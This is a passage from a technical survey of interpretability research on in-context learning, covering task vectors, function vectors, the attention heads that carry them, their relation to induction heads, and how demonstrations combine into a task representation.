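The demonstrations may still influence the output. Without competing demonstrations, the vector for picking the first item scored 0.96 or higher in six of the seven models and 0.74 in GPT-J. Unless the conflict test used GPT-J, the drop to 0.78 suggests some interference. Hendel and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the vector's ordinary loss of accuracy and partly, perhaps, to the demonstrations. They do not report how often the model kept performing task A, a rate that would distinguish interference from other errors.

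### The same swap at other tokens

The task could be represented at many positions besides the last token. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested this on newer models, Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion). They used 14 simple tasks, including antonyms and English-to-French translation. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, on separate lines, so every demonstration of every task shares five tokens: the "Q", its colon, the line break, the "A" and its colon.

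Li and colleagues copied the state at each of these tokens into the matching position of a prompt without demonstrations, searching for the best layer separately for each position. Only the state at the colon after "A", the last token before the answer, reliably restored task performance. States from the other positions restored almost no performance on most tasks. The few partial successes included matching products to companies and picking the first of five words. They think these occurred because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input.

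Yet the other positions did contain information about the task. Once the prompt contained at least one complete demonstration, linear classifiers could use any of the five tokens to identify, with almost perfect accuracy, which of the 14 tasks was being demonstrated. Differences in vocabulary explain part of this, since a translation prompt contains French words. But accuracy remained high on nine list tasks, such as reversing a list or choosing its middle item, that all draw on the same words.

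Li and colleagues call this widespread task information inert, in contrast to the active representation at the final colon. Their swap supports the slightly weaker claim that a state from one of the other positions, copied alone into an otherwise empty prompt, isn't enough to restore the task. In the original prompt, the same state could still contribute, for instance by supplying information that attention later moves to the final colon.

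Swaps across positions also weaken the contrast. Li and colleagues partly restored some tasks by copying the state at the colon after "Q" onto the final colon instead of its own position. In Qwen3, the final colon's state also had some effect when they inserted it at other positions. The effect of a swap therefore depends on the position that receives the state as well as the information in it.

### More demonstrations, and tasks that do not transfer

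A single state can combine evidence from many demonstrations. Li and colleagues took vectors from the final colon of prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and inserted each into a prompt that had none. Vectors from longer prompts restored more accuracy, and the ratio of restored accuracy to the model's ordinary accuracy stayed fairly stable.

Two of the 14 tasks were exceptions in Gemma 3. One asks how many of three words are colours (the answer for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two"), and the other asks how many are fruits. All three sizes of the model counted more accurately with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy.

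Counting tasks may transfer poorly because counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and the last token's state doesn't include everything needed to do so. Or the state may include everything needed, but inserting it doesn't restart the process. Replacing the state may also do damage by deleting whatever the earlier layers had worked out about the new list at the final colon. Adding a function vector, the summed output of a small set of attention heads, avoids that deletion, but Li and colleagues found that the counting tasks still transferred poorly.

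In Qwen3, four tasks fell below the same 50% threshold at every model size. Two were again counting tasks, and the others were picking the first of five words and translating English to French. French translation worked well in LLaMA 13B but poorly in Pythia 2.8B, so whether a task transfers depends partly on the model. Scores for translation and antonyms are somewhat low throughout because Li and colleagues accepted only one exact answer per query, even when a synonym would be correct.

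### Longer outputs

One-word answers are too short to show how long an inserted vector keeps working, so Li and colleagues also used tasks with several answers. In one, the model gives the antonyms of three words, so "fall, everybody, intact" becomes "rise, nobody, broken". In others, it reverses or shifts a whole list. In mixed tasks, it handles each word differently. For example, it turns "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes" by giving an antonym, a capital city and a French translation. The researchers inserted the vector once, at the colon before the first answer, and then let the model write the rest.

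On some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, the vector's effect lasted through the whole output. On others it faded, most clearly on mixed tasks, where the model produced the first answer but usually not the later ones. The mixed tasks were not too hard for the model, because Li and colleagues measured the decline only on cases it had answered completely correctly with eight demonstrations in the prompt.

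The vector may not contain instructions for the whole output, even if its effect lasts. While writing the later words, the model can attend to the edited colon at layer $L$ and above, but it can also attend to the words it has already written. Once it has written "rise" as the counterpart of "fall", the text contains an example of an antonym, which may help the model continue with "nobody". In a mixed task, the first answer doesn't help in this way, because an antonym doesn't indicate that the next word should be a capital city.

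Some of the information for later parts of a mixed task appears at the commas between the answers. Li and colleagues took the state at a comma in a prompt with eight demonstrations and copied it onto the matching comma in a prompt with none. The next answer was correct 29.5–45.5% of the time in Gemma 3 and 19.8–29.3% in Qwen3, depending on the model's size. When they copied the final colon's state onto the comma instead, accuracy was at most 0.4%. The comma's effect ended with the next answer, and accuracy on anything later was at most 1.6%.

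These comma swaps worked less well than swaps for a single task. Li and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the full representation of a later subtask over the colon and the comma. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the colon's vector also differed somewhat between antonyms alone and antonyms at the start of a mixed task. The difference may include information about the later parts, but not enough to make the model perform them.

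A steering edit at the start of an answer may therefore not last until the end. A text whose task changes partway may need a new edit at each change. Li and colleagues replaced one state at one layer at a time, so their results don't show whether editing several layers or positions at once would work better.

### How much one vector can express

Tasks in which the right operation depends on the query are harder for a single vector than mixed tasks, which require different operations in sequence. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones, and that this limits what it can express.

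They derive the limit for a simplified transformer made only of attention layers without the softmax. The network learns linear regression in context: each prompt gives examples of $y = Wx$ for a new matrix $W$, and the network must predict the output for a new $x$. Earlier work had shown that a single attention layer can do this by estimating the matrix from the $n$ demonstrations:

$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{y} = \hat{W} x$$

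Each demonstration adds a term of rank one, which means that on its own the term can produce outputs in only one direction. With several demonstrations, the terms together can cover several directions. If the prompt contains only a query and an inserted vector, the sum has a single term. Writing the vector's input part as $x_\theta$ and its output part as $y_\theta$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{W} x \propto y_\theta \,(x_\theta \cdot x)$$

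For every query, this is a multiple of the same vector $y_\theta$.

A two-way task must turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$. Since both are outputs, both must be multiples of $y_\theta$, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Then $y = \hat{W}x = c\hat{W}y = cx = c^2 y$, which requires $c = 1$ or $c = -1$. On a two-way task, a rank-one matrix can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in a real model by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model must switch the case of each letter, so the correct answer is "d". The table gives results for LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. The forward direction is named first.

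| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Demonstrations, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present tense to gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Switching case is the clearest failure. The model does it perfectly with demonstrations, and with a vector it can do either direction alone. On the two-way task with a vector, it produces the right letter, but its choice of upper or lower case is close to chance. The translation result is weaker evidence because accuracy on the two-way task was low even with demonstrations.

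The limit did not hold for two tasks. The vector scored 0.98 on copying letters and 0.73 on antonyms, where demonstrations scored 0.83. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in the mathematics, with copying as $x = y$ and antonyms as $x = -y$. The match for antonyms depends on the model representing "hot" and "cold" as something like negatives of each other. A simpler possible explanation is that "give the opposite" is one familiar instruction that works in both directions, so the model may not need to combine two tasks.

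Taken literally, the rank-one limit is too strict for real models. It would force the outputs for all 26 letters to lie along one line, yet the vector for uppercase reaches 0.91 in LLaMA 7B. Presumably the model's weights already link "a" to "A" and "b" to "B", so the vector only has to select that kind of link. The theory correctly predicts that two-way tasks are harder for a vector, but it doesn't describe everything the later layers can do with one.

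In the simplified networks, a task vector performed about as well as one real demonstration, but in LLaMA 13B, a vector made from ten demonstrations did much better on some kinds of task. It scored 85.2% on grammar tasks, compared with 56.2% for one real demonstration, and 73.5% on translation, compared with 57.8%. On factual tasks, the two were nearly equal. The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* accordingly refers to a "representative" demonstration, distilled from the original ones. That wording fits these results better, since a demonstration distilled from ten can be more informative than any one of them.

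### Several vectors, or a trained one

If one vector acts like one demonstration, several vectors should be able to express more. Dong and colleagues therefore took a prompt with a few real demonstrations and replaced the state at every arrow with a separate vector. A prompt with four demonstrations and a query has five arrows, so they used five vectors, each extracted from a different set of examples.

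On two-way tasks in LLaMA 13B, inserting vectors at every arrow rather than only the last raised scores by one or two percentage points, which is similar to the variation between repeated trials. With four demonstrations, the prompt scored 67.2% without any insertion, 70.4% with one vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with vectors at all five. With one demonstration, the figures were 44.8%, 60.4% and 61.8%. The small gain is consistent with the theory, but most of the errors remain. Extra vectors may help so little because each one summarises examples of both directions in much the same way.

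A single vector can hold more than one task if researchers train it instead of extracting it. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to find one vector that made a model perform up to nine tasks. The prompt contained only the vector, a task number and the query, with no instructions. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy did not measurably fall as the number of tasks grew.

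So a vector of this size can hold several mappings, and the later layers can select one based on the rest of the prompt. The two-way failure must come from what the model writes into its own state during a normal run, or from how it reads that state at the final token. The comparison isn't exact, because the task number specified which mapping to use, and the trained vector was inserted much earlier, at a placeholder token before the query. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) similarly argues that the quality of the model's own representation does not limit trained vectors in general.

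The vectors that Hendel and colleagues extract are states the model itself produced from the demonstrations, so their success is evidence about how the model handles demonstrations. The success of a vector trained by gradient descent shows only that some state would make the model perform the task.

Ardoin and colleagues also trained a small network to weight each token's state in a written instruction, such as "Give me the capital city of a country I name", and used the weighted sum as the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they took the states from layer 12 and inserted the sum at layer 2. On the training tasks, tested with new wordings and queries, the vector gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the full instruction and 34.0% for a prompt with neither. On three tasks outside the training set, the vector gave 63.0% and the full instruction 95.0%. The model's middle-layer states thus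 contain most of the information needed for the training tasks, but the learned weighting does not fully generalise to new ones.

### When training produces a task vector

The models in these experiments learned from huge collections of text, so it is hard to say why they form task vectors. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch. One of their tasks was again linear regression, in which the network had to infer a hidden set of weights from each prompt. In a three-layer network, an extracted vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. Ordinary demonstrations gave somewhat lower error than the vector.

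Whether task vectors emerged depended on the prompt format. They emerged when each output directly followed its input, and the useful state was then at the outputs. When Yang and colleagues put a separator between input and output, like the arrow Hendel and colleagues use, they found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that a language model learns what an arrow means in pretraining and uses it as a place to summarise the task, while nothing would lead a network trained only on numbers to do so.

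Dong and colleagues, in contrast, obtained working vectors from small networks trained with a separator. Their networks used simplified attention and explicit information about each token's position, which those of Yang and colleagues lacked, and this may explain the difference. Their theory also offers a reason why training might produce task vectors. The separator did not by itself make their networks more accurate, but the summary stored there became useful when training randomly deleted some tokens, because it served as a backup copy of the demonstrations. Large language models often train without such deletions, though Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances during training play a similar role.

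In the regression networks, vectors were clearest with three to five layers and often faded in deeper networks, where the task information seemed to spread over several layers. They were also clearest after a few examples, just before more examples stopped helping, and then became less distinct. Gemma 3's vectors, by contrast, kept improving up to 32 examples on most tasks. Results from small networks may not hold in detail for large ones, but they show that a swap can fail because the information is spread out rather than missing.

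A vector also works only if later layers have learned to respond to it. Han, Song and colleagues trained a small transformer on a mixture of regression tasks and found that it began to represent the tasks separately at the same stage of training as it developed a different method for solving each one. Swapping hidden states showed that tasks whose representations still overlapped also shared a method. How well the tasks could be told apart inside the network predicted its performance on them.

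Yang and colleagues then trained networks explicitly to form task vectors. They added a second term to the usual prediction error, which measures the network's error when it receives only a new query and a state copied from a chosen layer of its run on the demonstrations. In eight-layer networks trained without this term, inserted vectors did hardly better than chance. In networks trained with it, they worked almost as well as demonstrations if the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the network. Both kinds of network were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts, so a transformer can learn tasks in context without storing them in a single state that works when copied elsewhere.

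## The attention heads that carry the task

A task vector is the whole state at the final colon, so it includes everything the model has stored there, not just the task. Todd and colleagues looked for the parts of that state that carry the task itself. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the researchers tested each head separately and added up the outputs of the most effective ones. They called this sum a function vector.

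### From single heads to a function vector

The method begins with good prompts, each with ten correct demonstrations of a task $t$. For every head, Todd and colleagues averaged the output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of 100 such prompts:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Because the queries differ, averaging removes much of what is specific to any one query, such as "hot". The average keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes their format as well as the task.

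To separate the two, Todd and colleagues inserted the average into prompts with shuffled labels, such as "big : tôt, early : grand, hot :", which keep the format and vocabulary but not the task. The head's causal indirect effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

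where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt. A head that carries only the format should score close to zero, because the shuffled prompt already supplies it. Let $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ be the $i$th of $n$ shuffled prompts for task $t$, with $T$ tasks in all. The average indirect effect is the mean gain over all of these prompts:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{nT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})$$

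In a toy example, a head's output has two numbers. On three good French prompts it gives $(2, 1)$, $(4, 1)$ and $(3, 4)$, so its average is $(3, 2)$. On the shuffled prompt above it gives $(1, 0)$, and the model assigns "chaud" a probability of 0.10. Replacing $(1, 0)$ with $(3, 2)$ raises the probability to 0.16, a causal indirect effect of 0.06. If the gain on a second shuffled French prompt is 0.02, the head's average for French is 0.04. If its average for antonyms is 0.06, its average indirect effect over the two tasks is 0.05.

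That would make it one of the best heads in a real model. The highest average indirect effect was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so no head restores a task by itself. Todd and colleagues therefore took the highest-ranked heads as a set $\mathcal{A}$ and summed their averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" builds each task's vector from 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, or 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. The heads are the same for every task and only their average outputs differ, so GPT-J's French and antonym vectors come from the same ten heads. These heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the demonstrated outputs, which are "small" and "late" in the running example.

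*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found high-scoring heads elsewhere, from the middle to the late layers of GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. But its tasks concern negation, and it measured the gain on prompts without demonstrations instead of on shuffled prompts. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the method from text to relations between objects in an image. It makes its uninformative prompts by pairing objects that do not have that relation.

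### The 2023 results

Todd and colleagues applied a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. The first row uses the average of the whole state instead of a function vector.

| Model and added vector | Shuffled labels, before | Shuffled labels, after | No demonstrations, before | No demonstrations, after |
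|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, average state | 39.1% | 79.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's ordinary performance the vector restores, not accuracy on all queries. In GPT-J, including all queries barely changed the vector's effect.

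Shuffled prompts probably give higher scores because they already show the format and the kind of answer expected, so the vector only has to supply the relation between input and output. On 34 other tasks, tested without demonstrations, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on some tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

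Yin and Steinhardt later tested function vectors on shuffled prompts in their twelve models. The vectors recovered most of the ordinary accuracy in all but a few cases. The clear exception was Pythia 2.8B, which also had a weak task vector for French. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that its unusually narrow attention heads may be the reason.

A vector extracted from lists of word pairs also works in running text. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J sentences such as 'The word "x", means' and added the antonym vector at the last token and at each generated token. The antonym appeared within five tokens 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector. The vector could even override a prompt for a synonym. Given such a prompt for "injure", the model wrote "heal", and across all words, adding the vector to this prompt produced antonyms 52.7% of the time.

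The results depended on task and wording. The French vector worked 51.2% of the time after 'The word "x", means' but only 19.0% after "When I think of x, I usually". It sometimes changed the language of the whole continuation. For example, GPT-J translated "link" as "lien" and then continued in French. Since the vector was present at every new token, the French continuation does not show that a single edit would last that long.

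### What the vector triggers

Adding a function vector becomes much less effective about two thirds of the way through the model and has almost no effect in the last layers. If the vector simply made certain output words more likely, it should be about equally effective at any layer, because the residual stream carries an addition through to the end. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers later components that perform the task, rather than performing it itself.

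*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this by disabling some of those components. Its tasks are pattern rules such as ABA, in which the first item returns after the second, and ABB, in which the second repeats. In Gemma 2-2B, a function vector raised accuracy without demonstrations from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%. Zeroing nine retrieval heads at the last token cut accuracy with the function vector to 13% and 29%. So the vector supplied the rule, but the model needed other heads to apply it. However, the experimenters had multiplied the vector by 25, so its size may be well outside the range ordinary prompts produce.

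Antonyms provide a separate argument against a simple shift between word meanings. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ turned the representation of "hot" into that of "cold" and the other way round:

$$e_{\text{hot}} + v = e_{\text{cold}}, \qquad e_{\text{cold}} + v = e_{\text{hot}}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the vector would do nothing and the two words would have the same representation. Yet one antonym vector works in both directions. The same argument applies to longer cycles. Seven equal steps through the week should lead back to the start, which would require $7v = 0$, but with a "next item" vector GPT-J answers "Sunday" with "Monday" and "December" with "January".

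Todd and colleagues also looked at the words a function vector encodes. They passed it through the model's final matrix, as if it were a last-layer state, and read off the most likely tokens. The vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the antonym vector gave words such as "negate" and "destroy". The French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

To test whether these words are all that matters, they built new vectors by optimisation. One kind had to match the original's probabilities for its top 100 tokens, and the other its probabilities for all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. They then added the new vectors to GPT-J in prompts without demonstrations:

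| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The middle column shows that the most prominent output words are rarely enough. The last column is harder to interpret because a vector in GPT-J has only a few thousand numbers, so matching the probabilities of 50,000 tokens exactly would nearly determine its direction. The high score for French could mean that the optimisation almost recovered the original vector, rather than that a list of favoured words can specify translation.

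After the edit, the model promotes words that fit the query. For the query "South Africa", the capital-city vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, but that of "London" by only 1.3. For "static", the antonym vector promoted "flexible" and "dynamic". Each task's vector is the same for every query, so the model must combine it with the query.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

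If function vectors represent tasks as directions, it may be possible to combine them by arithmetic. For a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first country. From these they composed a vector for the capital of the last country:

$$v^*_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

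Subtracting "copy the first item" leaves the changes from copying to naming capitals and from the first item to the last. The correct answer for this list is "Paris". The table compares the composed vector with one extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task. The results cover all queries, including those the model got wrong when given demonstrations.

| Model | Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
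|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-J | English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | Capital city | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | English to French | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | Capital city | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 70B | English to French | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector for capitals gave higher accuracy than even the demonstrations, but in Llama 2 13B it reached only half the accuracy of the extracted vector. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector did at least as well as the extracted one on all eight tasks tested. Both vectors failed on French in that model, so the composed vector's low score there was not due to the arithmetic. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition can work because the model uses one mechanism to select a word from a list and another to transform it.

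### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Three of GPT-J's ten function-vector heads also behaved like induction heads when Todd and colleagues tested them on repeated random tokens. This overlap makes it hard to tell which behaviour helps the model learn from demonstrations. Ranking heads by average indirect effect can't separate the two, because it measures whether a head can help restore a task, but not whether the model needs that head.

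Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in their twelve models for function-vector and induction behaviour. The function-vector score was the average indirect effect, and the induction score was the share of a head's attention that fits the induction pattern on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. They compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Still, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

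That correlation can distort an ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy (accuracy on prompts with a few demonstrations) fell more than when they removed random heads. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, most of this extra loss disappeared in the larger models. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large loss. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, to avoid choosing heads that suited only the test tasks.

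Earlier ablations had supported the opposite conclusion. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) presented evidence for the role of induction, partly by blocking specific attention patterns. Yin and Steinhardt reply that such studies did not control for heads with both behaviours. This objection explains results from removing whole heads better than results from blocking only the induction pattern.

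They attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of metric. The token-loss difference is the model's prediction error at the 50th token minus its error at the 500th. Suppose these errors are 3.0 and 2.5, so the difference is 0.5. If removing some heads adds 0.4 to both errors, the difference is still 0.5. If removing other heads adds 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference falls to 0.3. By this metric, only the second group matters, although removing the first group increased the error more at both positions.

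A similar pattern appears in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in three newly trained models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four to 36 layers during training by copying blocks of layers, and one ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger reduction in the token-loss difference.

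Kapl and colleagues also plotted the damage at each position in a text. When they removed 9% of heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting later tokens. So induction heads score higher on the token-loss difference because their contribution grows with context, not necessarily because it is larger.

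How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on how its layers were created. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for later tokens. Removing many induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in these models than in the ordinary one.

### How the heads develop during training

In the Pythia models, induction heads form earlier in training than function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven models and found that strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined as the function-vector scores rose, but no head made the opposite change.

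Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. If so, removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should hurt accuracy less, but it hurts accuracy severely.

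Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. Induction may therefore have been important early in training, even if the finished model hardly needs it for these tasks. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still develop, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

### Faster ways to choose heads

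Ranking heads by average indirect effect is slow because each head needs its own run on each prompt. For GPT-J's 448 heads, 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task, that makes 201,600 patched runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all heads at once:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \left(\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\right) \cdot \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

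The gradient measures how quickly the answer's probability changes as the head's output changes. In the earlier example, the patch changes the output by $(3, 2) - (1, 0) = (2, 2)$. If the gradient is $(0.02, 0.01)$, the estimated gain in probability is $0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06$. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads this way. The estimate is accurate only if the probability changes roughly linearly between the two outputs.

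Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, used a different gradient-based method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the correct answer's score, dividing it at each step among the components that contributed to it. Special rules for operations such as normalisation reduce the noise that these operations add to ordinary gradients.

Their vectors came from written instructions instead of demonstrations. In each instruction, they marked by hand the words that define the task, such as "semantic opposite". A head's importance was the relevance of its attention from the last token to those words:

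$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\left(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\right)$$

Here $J$ is the set of marked positions, $A^h_{S,j}$ is the attention weight from the last position $S$ to position $j$, and $R$ is that weight's relevance to the answer $y$.

Pham and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, using the top 20 heads from each method. Relevance propagation processed about 500 times as many samples per minute and improved average accuracy by up to 0.194. In Llama 3.2 3B, only the heads it selected worked well enough to be useful on translation and capitalisation.

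This accuracy advantage applies when all tasks share one set of heads. When Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, the causal indirect effect did about as well. The two methods also chose mostly different heads, so a vector's high score does not show that its heads are the only ones able to carry the task.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their average output on a task differs from their average output on general text. Choosing the heads with the largest outputs works badly because some heads have large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task. Without subtracting the general-text average, only five or six of the ten heads chosen in GPT-J stayed the same, and the vector for capital cities stopped working entirely.

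Other heads respond to the task but push against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks where a rule determines whether a pair of numbers is labelled A or B. It divided candidate heads into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia 410M, on one family of rules, removing either group had a clear effect, but removing both left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, so testing them only as a single group would have made these heads seem to do nothing.

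The models started at only 55–61% accuracy on a task with two possible answers, so these heads may behave differently in a model that performs well. Wang also selected candidate heads by their direct effect on the answer's logit rather than by average indirect effect. The heads' roles could change with the task, as one group of cancellers in Pythia 410M supported correct answers on antonyms. An average over tasks, like the one in Todd and colleagues' ranking, can hide a head that helps with one task and hinders another.

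### One vector or many insertions

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of heads in different layers. In GPT-J, the ten heads include one in layer 8 and one in layer 24, but Todd and colleagues usually added the sum at layer 9. The layers between 9 and 24 then receive a signal that normally appears only later. To avoid this, they also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. In prompts without demonstrations, this worked about as well as the single vector on most of the six tasks, but worse on the French task and better on the past-tense task.

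Pham and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from putting each head's average output back at its original location. This gave higher accuracy than one summed vector in all three of their models and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 0.156. It also removes the need to search for the best layer. Their result could differ from the GPT-J result because they used newer models, instructions or more heads.

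The edit works more often than these accuracies suggest. Of 41 wrong answers on antonyms, 17 were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" instead of "evil", and nine were fragments like "un" that could begin a valid antonym. Counting these as correct raises accuracy to 0.96.

Pham and colleagues' example of translation into Spanish is less convincing. After "I love Yellowstone National Park", Llama 3.2 3B still wrote in English with the standard function vector. Their combined method produced "Me too!" and then questions in Spanish about the park, so it changed the language but did not translate the sentence.

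## How several examples combine into one task representation

A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show how the demonstrations in a single prompt combine. In "big : grand, early : tôt, hot :", each pair could supply its own evidence for French translation, and the model could combine that evidence at the final colon. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* that Gemma-2 2B combines evidence this way, but that on some tasks it must first pass information between the demonstrations.

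### Links between demonstrations

Bakalova and colleagues treated each input, output and separator in the prompt as a node, and attention between nodes as links. Cutting the link from "grand" to the final colon, for instance, means replacing the keys and values that the colon attends to at "grand" with those from a prompt of random words. "Tôt" still receives the original keys and values. They cut each link in all layers and heads simultaneously.

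They first kept only the links from each input to its own output, from each output to the last separator, and from the query to the last separator. This keeps the demonstrations separate, so information can reach "tôt" from "early" but not from "big : grand". They then restored the links from each input to the next and from each output to the next. The table gives Gemma-2 2B's accuracy with ten demonstrations.

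| Task | All links | Demonstrations separate | Neighbours linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalisation | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Links between demonstrations matter a great deal for the capital-city and capitalisation tasks but hardly at all for copying and the past tense. Larger models still need these links. On capitalisation, the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 both scored 1.00 when intact, but their accuracy fell to 0.16 and 0.34 respectively when the demonstrations were separated.

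Bakalova and colleagues use "contextualisation" for the exchange of information between demonstrations and "aggregation" for the collection of information at the last separator. Contextualisation happens in the lower half of the layers, and aggregation happens mostly in the middle and upper layers. Most of the function-vector heads take part in aggregation.

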